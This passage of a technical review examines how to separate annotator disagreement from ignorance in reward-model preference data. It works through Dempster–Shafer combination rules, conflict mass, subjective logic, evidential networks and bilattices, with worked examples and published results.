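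Such a rule needs both estimates because a pair with two votes for each response looks as divided as a pair with fifty votes for each. The next ten annotators of the first pair might all choose the same response, so the developer should collect more votes on it, but can keep the split on the second. The rule still doesn't separate noise from real disagreement, so the developer might preserve random votes as a difference in values.

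The synthetic test is better evidence than the HelpSteer3 result because it compares the ranking with known answers, but its success may not carry over to real data. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes earlier work in which methods that separated the two kinds of uncertainty in simulations did not consistently do so on real data. Measures of ignorance also picked up disagreement between annotators.

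### Correct estimates can be correlated

A low correlation between the two estimates doesn't show that either is right, since two random numbers are uncorrelated too. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues tested a version of their main model without the penalty or the separate projections on MAQA\*, a set of factual questions with several valid answers. Removing both raised the correlation between estimated ignorance and estimated ambiguity from 0.07 to 0.85, but it also raised the correlation between estimated and actual ambiguity from 0.45 to 0.91. The version that separated the two estimates less was therefore better at recognising ambiguous questions.

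They also used the estimates to sort questions into four groups and assigned an action to each. The table compares the main model with semantic entropy, a standard method based on how much a language model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Action | Ignorance | Ambiguity | Accuracy, separate heads | Accuracy, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer | Low | Low | 76% of 119 | 78% of 198 |
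| Collect more data | High | Low | 66% of 136 | 61% of 52 |
| Send to a person | Low | High | 83% of 127 | 79% of 53 |
| Abstain | High | High | 60% of 118 | 55% of 197 |

The paper counts the even group sizes as an advantage, because more questions can go to data collection or human review. Splitting two random scores at their medians would also produce groups of about equal size. The accuracy figures are more informative, but they follow nearly the same pattern for both methods.

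In many datasets, correct estimates of conflict and ignorance should be correlated. If four people judge each pair, the standard error of the vote share is 0.25 when the public is split 50–50 but 0.11 when it is split 95–5, so the same number of votes tells us less about the contested pair. Contested topics may also be rarer in the data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* therefore recommends testing for orthogonality instead, meaning that a change in one source of uncertainty should not change the estimate of the other. It reports that no current method fully meets both this requirement and a second one, consistency.

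Correlated estimates can still help a developer choose what to do. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a facial expression classifier on photographs that several people had labelled. Annotators' disagreement correlated with both the aleatoric estimate (0.66) and the epistemic estimate (0.59), so neither was specific to its source. But ambiguous faces were concentrated where the aleatoric estimate was high, and inputs unlike the training data were concentrated where the epistemic estimate was high.

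## What does Dempster–Shafer theory add, and does it work in practice?

Dempster–Shafer theory represents ignorance explicitly in each opinion and measures the conflict between two opinions when it combines them. Arthur Dempster published the combination rule in 1967, and Glenn Shafer built a general theory of evidence around it in 1976. Engineers mostly use the theory to merge readings from several sensors. For a preference pair, the opinions would come from annotators or principles instead of sensors.

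### Mass, belief and plausibility

Suppose either response A or response B is better. A mass function divides a total of 1 among A, B and "either". An annotator who has fairly strong reasons to prefer A might give A 0.8 and "either" 0.2. A probability of 0.8 for A would put the other 0.2 on B, but this annotator has no evidence for B and has left the 0.2 uncommitted.

The belief in an answer is the mass that supports it outright. Its plausibility is all the mass that is compatible with it. For any set of answers $X$,

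$$\text{Bel}(X) = \sum_{Y \subseteq X} m(Y), \qquad \text{Pl}(X) = \sum_{Y \cap X \neq \varnothing} m(Y)$$

For this annotator, A has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1, while B has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2. The gap between belief and plausibility is the mass on "either", and it measures ignorance. Someone who has not read the responses gives "either" a mass of 1, so each response has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Someone who knows that the question is a coin toss gives A and B a mass of 0.5 each, so the gap is 0. Belief and plausibility can serve as lower and upper bounds on a probability, which makes a mass function a simple kind of credal set.

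### Dempster's rule, worked through

Now a second annotator gives B 0.8 and "either" 0.2. Dempster's rule multiplies every mass in one opinion by every mass in the other, and assigns each product to the answers that both masses allow:

| | Second annotator: B, 0.8 | Second annotator: either, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: A, 0.8** | Contradiction, 0.64 | A, 0.16 |
| **First annotator: either, 0.2** | B, 0.16 | Either, 0.04 |

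The mass of 0.64 that falls on the contradiction is the conflict mass, usually written $\kappa$. In general,

$$\kappa = m_1(A)\,m_2(B) + m_1(B)\,m_2(A)$$

Dempster's rule then discards the conflict mass and divides everything else by $1 - \kappa$, here 0.36, so that the total is 1 again. A and B each get 0.444, and "either" gets 0.111. Ignorance has fallen from the 0.2 that each annotator started with, even though they contradicted each other. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) prove in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* that with two possible answers, any informative observation reduces the ignorance mass.

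Someone who sees only this result could still suspect a conflict, because A and B have equal support and little is left uncommitted. That clue disappears if one annotator is more confident. Suppose the first annotator gives A 0.99, the second gives B 0.9, and both leave the rest on "either". The conflict mass is 0.89, but the result is 0.91 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.01 for "either", which looks like near agreement on A.

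Philippe Smets proposed leaving out the division and keeping the 0.64 as a fourth quantity. Mass can then go to A, B, either or contradiction, which match the four truth values of a simple bilattice. Smets read mass on the contradiction as a possible sign that the true answer was missing from the list. This reading is only sometimes right for preferences, since both responses may be bad, but the public may also just be split between them.

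Other rules move the conflict mass somewhere else. The table applies five methods to the same two annotators.

| Method | A | B | Either | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster: discard the conflict and rescale | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | – |
| Smets: keep the conflict | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Yager: move the conflict to "either" | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | – |
| Proportional redistribution: return it to A and B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | – |
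| Average the two mass functions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |

Yager's rule is cautious, but it makes a contested pair look like an unfamiliar one. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a system that answers questions from several retrieved documents, has a setting for how much of the conflict to move to uncertainty. High values make the system more likely to abstain or mention the conflict, which suits safety-critical uses, while low values let it answer more questions.

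*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) defends Dempster's original rule by arguing that it penalises inconsistent inputs, such as those from a broken sensor or a sarcastic speaker, instead of averaging them. That makes sense for a broken sensor, but the contradiction between a speaker's cheerful words and flat voice is evidence of sarcasm. Similarly, disagreement between annotators may be what the developer wanted to learn about.

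### How conflict mass behaves as a measure

If the rescaling step is the only problem, a developer could follow Smets and use $\kappa$ as a score for contested cases, though $\kappa$ depends on much more than how evenly people are divided.

Suppose every annotator gives 0.3 to the response they prefer and 0.7 to "either". When several annotators support the same response, the uncommitted parts multiply, so five supporters leave $0.7^5 = 0.17$ uncommitted and have a combined support of 0.83. With $n_A$ supporters of A and $n_B$ supporters of B, the conflict mass is

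$$\kappa = \left(1 - 0.7^{\,n_A}\right)\left(1 - 0.7^{\,n_B}\right)$$

With one annotator on each side, the conflict mass $\kappa$ is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. With five on each side, it is $0.83 \times 0.83 = 0.69$, nearly eight times as large, although both votes are evenly split. A 9–1 vote scores 0.29, well above the 1–1 split, and a 90–10 vote scores 0.97. Without rescaling, further opinions can never reduce the conflict mass, because no opinion is compatible with a contradiction. A developer who ranked pairs by $\kappa$ would therefore partly be ranking them by the number of annotators.

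Conflict mass also depends on the annotators' stated confidence. If each annotator assigns a mass of 0.8 instead of 0.3 to their preferred response, the 1–1 split has a conflict mass of 0.64 instead of 0.09. Annotators rarely state masses, so the developer has to choose them. In MultiPref, where annotators judge responses significantly or slightly better, a developer might translate "significantly" as 0.8 and "slightly" as 0.3, although nothing in the data establishes that these values are right. A 2–2 vote would then have a conflict mass of 0.92 if all four preferences were significant and 0.26 if all were slight.

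Two annotators can agree completely and still produce conflict. If both are sure that the choice between A and B is 50/50, each assigns 0.5 to A and 0.5 to B, and their conflict mass $\kappa$ is 0.5. This happens because the formula counts any pairing of one annotator's mass on A with the other's mass on B as a contradiction, even when their opinions are identical. Like any score computed from anonymous votes, $\kappa$ also can't separate lasting disagreement from noise.

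### Zadeh's doctors and dependent witnesses

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published what became the standard objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, one doctor gives meningitis a mass of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while another gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The only combination that isn't contradictory is tumour with tumour, with a mass of $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$. The rule discards the contradictory combinations and rescales this mass to 1, which makes a tumour certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

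Defenders reply that the fault is in the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it no mass, and the second ruled out meningitis the same way. If both were right, only a tumour would remain. Complete certainty has a similar effect when there are just two answers. If one annotator puts all the mass on A, the result is 1 for A unless the other puts all the mass on B, in which case the rule divides by zero. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* limits the rescaling factor to 1,000 to avoid this.

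Combining opinions can produce a strange result even when conflict is low. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (Aragão and Alcântara, 2024) discusses another pair of doctors, first described by Jean Dezert. In a version with illustrative numbers, the first doctor assigns 0.9 to a tumour and 0.1 to "tumour or concussion". The second assigns 0.7 to meningitis, 0.2 to "tumour or concussion" and 0.1 to "any of the three". The conflict mass is 0.7, and the combined opinion is exactly the first doctor's. If the second doctor assigns only 0.1 to meningitis and divides the rest between the two vaguer answers, the conflict mass falls to 0.1, but the combined opinion stays the same.

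This case is less paradoxical than it looks, because the first doctor ruled out meningitis and the second has no evidence that separates a tumour from concussion, so nothing in the second opinion could change the first. Aragão and Alcântara propose a replacement rule that divides each vague mass equally among its answers before combining the opinions, but by their own calculation meningitis still gets zero. The example shows that a combined opinion can look the same at very different levels of conflict, so a developer who wants to know the conflict has to save $\kappa$ separately.

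Dependence between sources is a more serious problem for human judgements. Dempster's rule treats each opinion as independent evidence. If ten annotators each assign A a support of 0.3, the combined support is $1 - 0.7^{10} = 0.97$. That would be reasonable if each had noticed something different, but all ten may have been swayed by the same confident opening sentence. In that case there is only one piece of evidence, and the combined support should be 0.3.

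### Discounting, averaging and other repairs

Discounting moves part of every opinion to "either" before combining them. If a developer treats each of Zadeh's doctors as 95% reliable, all their masses shrink by 5% and the freed 0.05 goes to "any of the three". Meningitis and concussion then get 0.48 each and a tumour gets 0.01. This result is sensible but depends on the reliability figure. *EviRank* (2026), a method for estimating confidence when language models rank items, calculates an opinion's reliability as 1 minus its own uncertainty mass, so it discounts hesitant sources but doesn't protect against confident mistakes.

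Thierry Denœux's cautious rule, which Berlenko and Krinkin list among the alternatives, is meant for dependent sources. For simple opinions like these, it keeps only the strongest support for each answer. Ten annotators who each give A 0.3 then have a combined support of 0.3, so repeated evidence doesn't inflate the total. But a 9–1 vote, a 5–5 vote and a 1–1 vote all have a conflict mass of 0.09, because the rule ignores how many people are on each side.

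Averaging the mass functions also removes the effect of panel size. If each vote has a mass of 0.3, an even split gives 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.7 for "either", whether there are two annotators or a thousand. The drawback is that extra votes no longer reduce ignorance. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) combines discounting with an averaging rule to merge predictions from different kinds of input.

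A developer can also replace $\kappa$ with a distance between opinions, which fixes the coin-toss example because the distance is zero when two annotators agree exactly. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) is part of a large literature on managing conflict. Most of that literature comes from sensor fusion, where one of the sources is presumably wrong and the aim is to recover the truth. But if half the public prefers each response, neither half is a faulty source to discount.

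### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic replaces chosen masses with counts of evidence. Let $e_k$ be the amount of evidence for answer $k$, and let there be $K$ answers. As Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, set it out, the belief masses and the uncertainty mass are

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = K + \sum_k e_k$$

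Every such opinion corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to any number of answers. To make a decision, one divides $u$ among the answers, usually equally, and adds each share to the belief in that answer.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, distinguish vacuity, which comes from a lack of evidence, from dissonance, which comes from conflicting evidence. Vacuity is simply $u$. The usual formula for dissonance compares the belief in each answer with the belief in every other:

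$$\text{diss} = \sum_k b_k\, \frac{\sum_{j \neq k} b_j \left(1 - \frac{|b_j - b_k|}{b_j + b_k}\right)}{\sum_{j \neq k} b_j}$$

The bracket is 1 when two beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. With two answers, the formula reduces to twice the smaller belief, $2\min(b_A, b_B)$.

Suppose each vote counts as one unit of evidence and 5 of 10 annotators choose each response. Then $S = 12$, each belief is $5/12 = 0.42$, vacuity is $2/12 = 0.17$ and dissonance is 0.83. The table compares these measures with the conflict mass from annotators who each give 0.3.

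| Votes for A and B | Vacuity | Dissonance | Conflict mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Dissonance is a much better measure of a divided vote. As votes accumulate, it approaches twice the minority's share, so the 90–10 vote settles near 0.2 instead of rising towards 1. Vacuity falls as more votes arrive, whichever side they favour.

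However, vacuity and dissonance can't add up to more than 1, so they can't both be high. A model might have little direct evidence about a new moral question but good evidence, from similar questions, that people will be split on it. Subjective logic would represent that mostly as vacuity. The two measures also contain no more information than the two vote counts, so they can't separate conflict from noise either.

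### Networks that learn to output evidence

A new pair has no votes to count, so a model has to predict the evidence. Instead of the usual probabilities, an evidential neural network outputs one non-negative number per answer, used as the evidence $e_k$. A single run then gives a prediction, a vacuity and a dissonance, without the extra computation of an ensemble.

The difficulty is that the training data contain labels, not amounts of evidence. The standard loss is the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. For a label $y$ and a probability vector $p$, it equals

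$$\sum_k \left[\left(y_k - E[p_k]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(p_k)\right]$$

Training usually adds a penalty on evidence for answers other than the labelled one. The penalty measures how far the Dirichlet distribution is from a uniform one once the labelled answer's parameter is reset to 1.

Chen and colleagues object to both the variance term and the penalty. The variance shrinks as evidence grows, so the loss rewards unlimited evidence and encourages overconfidence. The penalty, meant to remove misleading evidence, also destroys information about how much evidence there is. The $K$ in the formula for $S$ sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh the starting uncertainty, and they object that its value is arbitrary.

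These faults matter a great deal for contested pairs. Suppose a network can set the evidence for each pair freely, and half the labels for a pair say A and half say B:

- Without the penalty, the prediction stays at 0.5 and the variance term pushes the evidence for both answers up without limit. Vacuity goes to 0 and dissonance to 1, even if only two people voted.
- With the penalty at full weight, each label for A pushes down the evidence for B, and each label for B pushes down the evidence for A. The loss is lowest when both have about 0.12 units. Vacuity is then 0.89 and dissonance 0.11, even if two million people voted.

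Under one common version of the loss, an even

 split in the labels would look like ignorance, even with many labels. If every label is A, the evidence for A grows without limit in both versions, even with a single label. Learned evidence therefore depends more on agreement between labels and the choice of loss than on the amount of data.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Re-EDL, drops the variance term and the penalty, makes the starting uncertainty adjustable and trains only the average prediction. This stops the loss from pushing contested pairs towards either extreme. But for an evenly split pair, any equal amounts of evidence for A and B now give the same loss, so the labels don't determine the vacuity, which depends instead on what the network has learned from other pairs. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) gives evidential networks a Bayesian basis with an adjustable prior and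 strength of evidence, so the developer must again choose how much the evidence counts.

Re-EDL did well on standard tests, including tests of whether a model is more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to subjective logic's output formula, which preserves the overall size of a network's outputs, whereas an ordinary output layer uses only the differences between them. An unfamiliar input may activate the network weakly and so produce little evidence, which could help detect a reward model's ignorance. These results are not evidence about human disagreement, and Gao and colleagues describe dissonance as typically arising when different parts or features of one input point to different answers.

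### Finding errors in vision-language models

The most encouraging results come from models that answer questions about images. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Dempster–Shafer theory to detect answers that contradict the image. The model's last layer scores each possible next word by adding up contributions from thousands of internal features. The method treats a positive contribution as evidence for the word and a negative one as evidence against it. A contribution of size $w$ becomes a mass of $1 - e^{-w}$, and masses for the same word combine by adding their $w$ values, which takes little compute. An answer's score is the highest conflict mass on any of its words.

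AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. On three models, conflict mass improved AUROC by an average of 4%, 10% and 7% over other measures that use one run of the model.

*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to score conflict and ignorance separately. It averaged the scores over all the words in an answer and tested four small models on four kinds of failure. The last column gives the best result from five existing methods for each row.

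| Type of failure | Conflict score | Ignorance score | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| Jailbreaks (harmful answers induced by attacks) | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.752 |
| Images altered to mislead the model | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
| Images unlike the training data | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.694 |
| Average | 0.812 | 0.783 | 0.707 |

The results partly fit the theory. Conflict is better at detecting hallucinations, and ignorance is better at detecting failures on unfamiliar images. But the conflict score also does very well on unfamiliar images, so it isn't specific to conflict. On the model InternVL2.5, ignorance is better at detecting hallucinations, scoring 0.768 against 0.611 for conflict. For jailbreaks, the average gain over existing methods is negligible, and on Qwen2.5-VL the conflict score reached only 0.535, against 0.842 for a method designed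 to detect jailbreaks.

The name "ignorance" may also be misleading, because in the published formula a word's contribution to this score depends only on the evidence against it. A word with strong evidence for it and none against it therefore contributes as much as a word with no evidence at all.

Both papers compare a model's answers with known correct ones, and the conflict is among the model's own features. A reward model's features could conflict over a response that all annotators agree on. They could also all favour a response that divides the public, if the training data under-represented one side.

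### Fusing the opinions of language models

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, used Dempster's rule in DEAR, a system in which several language models debate a problem. In ordinary debates, models in the minority often switch from correct answers to the majority's answer. DEAR measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are, turns these similarities into opinions, and uses two small trained controllers to choose which models are shown each other's answers and how varied their next answers should be.

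With the language model Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3% on mathematics problems and 73.7% on question answering, compared with 65.3% and 65.5% for a standard debate. Accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues replaced Dempster's rule with an average, so the rule seems to have helped. They found that choosing which models read each other mattered most.

The masses in DEAR describe how much each model should consult each of the others, not which answer is right, and similarity between models counts as evidence. When two models disagree, there is less evidence and the uncertainty mass is larger, so DEAR records disagreement as something like ignorance. The uncertainty mass is large even when the models are perfectly similar. With three models, each has at most 2 units of evidence from its peers, so the uncertainty mass is never below $3/(3+2) = 0.6$. DEAR is evidence that Dempster's rule can be useful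 inside a larger trained system, but not that it can measure conflict between judgements.

### A failure on legal cases

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested whether combining evidence formally improves predictions of court decisions. The task was to predict from the facts of 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases whether the court found a violation in each. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies scored each paragraph of facts, about 20 to 25 per case, and several methods then combined the scores.

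| Method of combining paragraphs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.834 |
| Belief propagation, with a correction for overlapping evidence | 0.820 |
| Bayesian odds | 0.817 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.541 |

Dempster's rule ranked the cases barely better than chance. When a further step let the system commit to an answer only if its confidence was high enough, about three-quarters of the answers based on Dempster's rule were wrong. Saka removed the rule from the system.

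Long chains of evidence are a problem for Dempster's rule because they can push the combined belief close to certainty even when each piece is weak. If each of 25 paragraphs gives "violation" a mass of only 0.5 and leaves the rest uncommitted, the combined belief is $1 - 0.5^{25}$, or 0.99999997. Cases with quite different facts can all end up near certainty, where small errors change their ranking. The rule also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and paragraphs about the same events are far from independent. Saka corrected the Bayesian methods for overlap but did not report a discounted version of Dempster's rule, so the result is stronger evidence against the plain rule than against corrected versions of it.

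Dempster's rule doesn't account for all the damage in this study. When Saka combined paragraph scores from language models, one measure of calibration error rose from about 0.16 to 0.46 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.21 to 0.46 with GPT-5.5. Saka attributes this mainly to the Bayesian step, which assumed that 90% of cases were violations, as in the training data, when the test sample had 50%. The AUROC of 0.541 comes from the word-frequency model, so the study doesn't show how badly Dempster's rule alone would handle scores from a language model.

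### Does the rule or the set-up make the difference?

Berlenko and Krinkin studied robot maps in which each square is either occupied or free, a problem with the same structure as a preference pair. Engineers have used conflict between successive readings to detect moving objects, because a passing person makes a square look occupied and then free. Earlier studies also reported more accurate maps with Dempster–Shafer theory than with Bayesian updating, but they chose the strength of a single sensor reading separately for each method.

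When Berlenko and Krinkin did the same in one experiment, Dempster's rule drew object boundaries 12% more sharply than Bayesian updating. When they matched the readings so that one reading gave the same probability under both methods, Bayesian updating was 22% better. It also did better in all 15 comparisons in their simulations, though by small amounts, and a robot planning its route did equally well with either map. Under another reasonable way of matching the readings, Dempster's rule did better in all 15 comparisons on boundary sharpness and another 15 on the accuracy of its probabilities.

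The choice between the rules therefore mattered less than how the researchers turned a reading into a mass function. Developers who apply the theory to annotators similarly have to decide how much mass to assign to a vote. Berlenko and Krinkin tested only final probabilities, not whether belief and plausibility are useful as a range, so their results don't count against the theory as a way of recording ignorance.

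### What exists for reward models

No published reward model appears to have been trained to output conflict mass, and an ordinary reward model's scores aren't enough to calculate it. Berlenko and Krinkin's matching formula turns a probability $p$ of at least 0.5 into a mass of $2p - 1$ on the favoured answer and puts the rest on "either". For example, a Bradley–Terry margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, so the favoured answer gets 0.76 and "either" gets 0.24. A margin of 0 puts all the mass on "either", so a pair that splits the public evenly would look the same as one that nobody had judged.

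The closest existing design is the reward model of Hong and colleagues, which outputs a preference and an amount of evidence as a Beta distribution. Subjective logic can translate this output directly if both parameters are at least 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the ideal output for an evenly split pair translates to a vacuity of 0.67 and a dissonance of 0.33 when the model has read one example judgement, and to a vacuity of 0.11 and a dissonance of 0.89 when it has read 16. Because the evidence score grows with the number of examples, the pair would change from mostly unknown to mostly contested even if nobody else voted on it.

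## What do bilattices add?

A bilattice is a set of truth values with two orders, one for how true a claim is and one for how much information there is about it. The kind useful for a reward model gives each response one number for support and another for opposition, which distinguishes strong reasons on both sides from no reasons on either. In Dempster–Shafer theory, conflict arises from combining two opinions, but a bilattice can record it in a single opinion.

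### Belnap's four values

In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap, building on work by Michael Dunn, imagined a computer that receives reports from several sources and has to answer questions from them. Ciucci and Dubois (2019), in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information*, describe the four labels the computer can attach to a claim:

- True: at least one source affirmed the claim and none denied it.
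- False: at least one source denied it and none affirmed it.
- Both: one source affirmed it and another denied it.
- Neither: no source reported anything about it.

The truth order puts "false" at the bottom and "true" at the top. "Both" and "neither" lie between them and are not ranked against each other. The information order puts "neither" at the bottom and "both" at the top, with "true" and "false" in between. In *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, Jakl (2025) traces the four alternatives back to early Indian logic but credits Belnap with identifying the two orders.

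These labels are too coarse to summarize annotators' judgments, because one dissenter in a thousand changes "true" to "both". Later logicians allowed degrees. Matthew Ginsberg gave the general definition of bilattices, Melvin Fitting showed how to build them from pairs of positive and negative parts, and Umberto Rivieccio proved that all the typical ones can be built this way.

### Support and opposition

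Let $s$ be the support for a claim and $o$ the opposition to it, each between 0 and 1. "True" is then (1, 0), "false" is (0, 1), "both" is (1, 1) and "neither" is (0, 0). The two orders become

$$(s_1, o_1) \leq_{\text{truth}} (s_2, o_2) \iff s_1 \leq s_2 \text{ and } o_1 \geq o_2$$

$$(s_1, o_1) \leq_{\text{info}} (s_2, o_2) \iff s_1 \leq s_2 \text{ and } o_1 \leq o_2$$

The claim that the chatbot should advise its user to tell the friend about the cheating partner might get the pair (0.9, 0.9) if there are strong reasons on both sides. A claim that nobody has considered gets (0, 0). The difference $s - o$ is 0 for both claims, so a model that keeps only the difference scores them the same, but the sum is 1.8 for the first and 0 for the second. Flanigan and Si's strength and decisiveness are the same sum and difference, applied to one person's reasons for choosing A or B.

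Suppose one annotator gives the claim (0.8, 0.3) and another gives it (0.4, 0.7). A bilattice has two operations for merging their reports and two more that correspond to "and" and "or".

| Operation | Support | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything either annotator reports | Larger | Larger | (0.8, 0.7) |
| Keep only what both report | Smaller | Smaller | (0.4, 0.3) |
| "And" | Smaller | Larger | (0.4, 0.7) |
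| "Or" | Larger | Smaller | (0.8, 0.3) |

"And" and "or" are meant for joining different claims, such as "the response is helpful" and "the response is harmless". Negation swaps the two numbers, so the first annotator's pair for the opposite claim is (0.3, 0.8).

Keeping everything that any annotator reports preserves the conflict, and repeated opinions don't inflate it. A hundred copies of the first annotator would still give (0.8, 0.3), whereas conflict mass tends to grow with the size of the panel. But one extreme annotator can decide the result. If 999 people give (1, 0) and one gives (0, 1), the merged pair is (1, 1), the same as for a 500–500 split. Keeping only what everyone reports gives (0, 0) for both panels, so a contested claim looks unknown.

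Averaging would separate the two panels, giving (0.999, 0.001) for one and (0.5, 0.5) for the other. But when annotators have to choose a side, average support and average opposition always add up to 1, so the second number is redundant. For it to add information, annotators have to be able to report reasons on both sides or on neither.

### The link to Dempster–Shafer masses

Support and opposition can also serve as two separate pieces of evidence. The first gives "true" a mass of $s$ and leaves $1-s$ uncommitted. The second gives "false" a mass of $o$ and leaves $1-o$ uncommitted. If they are independent, we can multiply their masses:

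| | Opposition: false, $o$ | Opposition: uncommitted, $1-o$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Support: true, $s$** | Both, $so$ | True, $s(1-o)$ |
| **Support: uncommitted, $1-s$** | False, $o(1-s)$ | Neither, $(1-s)(1-o)$ |

The four products add up to 1. They come from Dempster's multiplication without the rescaling, as Smets proposed, and the mass on "both" is the conflict mass. The pair (0.9, 0.9) gives 0.81 for "both", 0.09 each for "true" and "false", and 0.01 for "neither". The pair (0, 0) puts all the mass on "neither".

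The four masses also determine the pair, because "both" plus "true" equals $s$, and "both" plus "false" equals $o$. So when the evidence is independent, the pair and the masses contain the same information, and the bilattice adds only its orders and operations.

The formula assumes that seeing a reason for a response is independent of seeing a reason against it, which is doubtful for annotators. Suppose half of them see a good reason for a response and half see a good reason against it, so $s = o = 0.5$. The share who see both is 0 if these are different people and 0.5 if they are the same people, but the formula gives 0.25 either way. In general, the share can be anything from $\max(0, s+o-1)$ to $\min(s, o)$. A developer who wants to know whether the conflict is between people or within them has to keep each person's two answers together.

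*Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2024) studies probabilities that don't require independence. One of its logics divides all cases into pure belief, pure disbelief, conflict and uncertainty. Another gives every claim separate positive and negative measures, which can add up to more or less than 1.

Dempster–Shafer theory usually deals with contradictions between sources, but a single source can contradict itself, as a witness in court might. A source can also give no information, as when a newspaper doesn't mention an event. In the usual theory, one person's belief in a claim and belief in its negation can't add up to more than 1. Belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic remove this limit, so an annotator torn between honesty and discretion could report 0.9 for both a claim and its negation.

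The earlier *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) connects this to the older practice of recording contradictory evidence as mass on the empty set. Both papers prove results about valid reasoning with such numbers but don't show how to learn the numbers from people's judgements.

### Preferences with seven truth values

Decision analysts have applied similar values directly to preferences. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (Greco and Słowiński, 2024) describes a dean who compares students from three perspectives that weight science and the humanities differently. Student 1 has 80 in mathematics, 90 in physics, 50 in literature and 70 in philosophy. Student 2 has 70, 80, 80 and 70 in the same subjects.

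The dean isn't sure of the exact weights, so the method lets each one vary by up to 15%, with the total fixed at 1. It then checks whether student 1 is at least as good as student 2 under all, some, or none of the permitted weights.

| Perspective | Weight of each science subject | Weight of each humanities subject | Score, student 1 | Score, student 2 | Is student 1 at least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
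| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 72.5 | 75 | No, for all weights |
| Moderately favours science | 0.3 | 0.2 | 75 | 75 | Depends on the weights |
| Strongly favours science | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80 | 75 | Yes, for all weights |

Under the scheme, this comparison is "fully contradictory" because the three perspectives give a yes, a no and an "it depends". A mix of only yes and no would be "contradictory". A mix of yes and "it depends" is "sometimes true", and a mix of no and "it depends" is "sometimes false". The other three values apply when all the perspectives agree on yes ("true"), no ("false") or "it depends" ("unknown").

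If the perspectives stand for principles or groups of annotators, "contradictory" corresponds to conflict and "unknown" to something like ignorance. Greco and Słowiński also give a simpler four-valued version, in which "sometimes true" counts as true and both kinds of contradiction count as contradictory.

The result depends on how far the weights may vary. If they may vary by 25% instead of 15%, some weights near equality favour student 1, so the first row of the table changes to "it depends" while the other two stay the same. The comparison becomes "sometimes true", which the four-valued version records as true. The dean's greater uncertainty about the weights has therefore turned a contradiction into a clear verdict. With all seven values, the dean could at least see that some perspectives were undecided.

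### Asking a language model two questions

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026, extending a 2025 paper) used one prompt to ask a language model whether it could verify a claim and another to ask whether it could refute it. They repeated each prompt and took the majority answer. Together, the two answers give one of Belnap's four values.

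The experiments used three large and three smaller models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best systems. The claims were 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA, and half of the answers were correct. The accuracy measure, macro-F1, averages performance on correct and incorrect answers. For the two-question method, it covers only claims that received a definite verdict of "true" or "false".

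| Benchmark | Models | Macro-F1, two questions | Macro-F1, one question | Definite verdict | "Both" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Large | 0.699 | 0.633 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.608 | 0.559 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Large | 0.736 | 0.657 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
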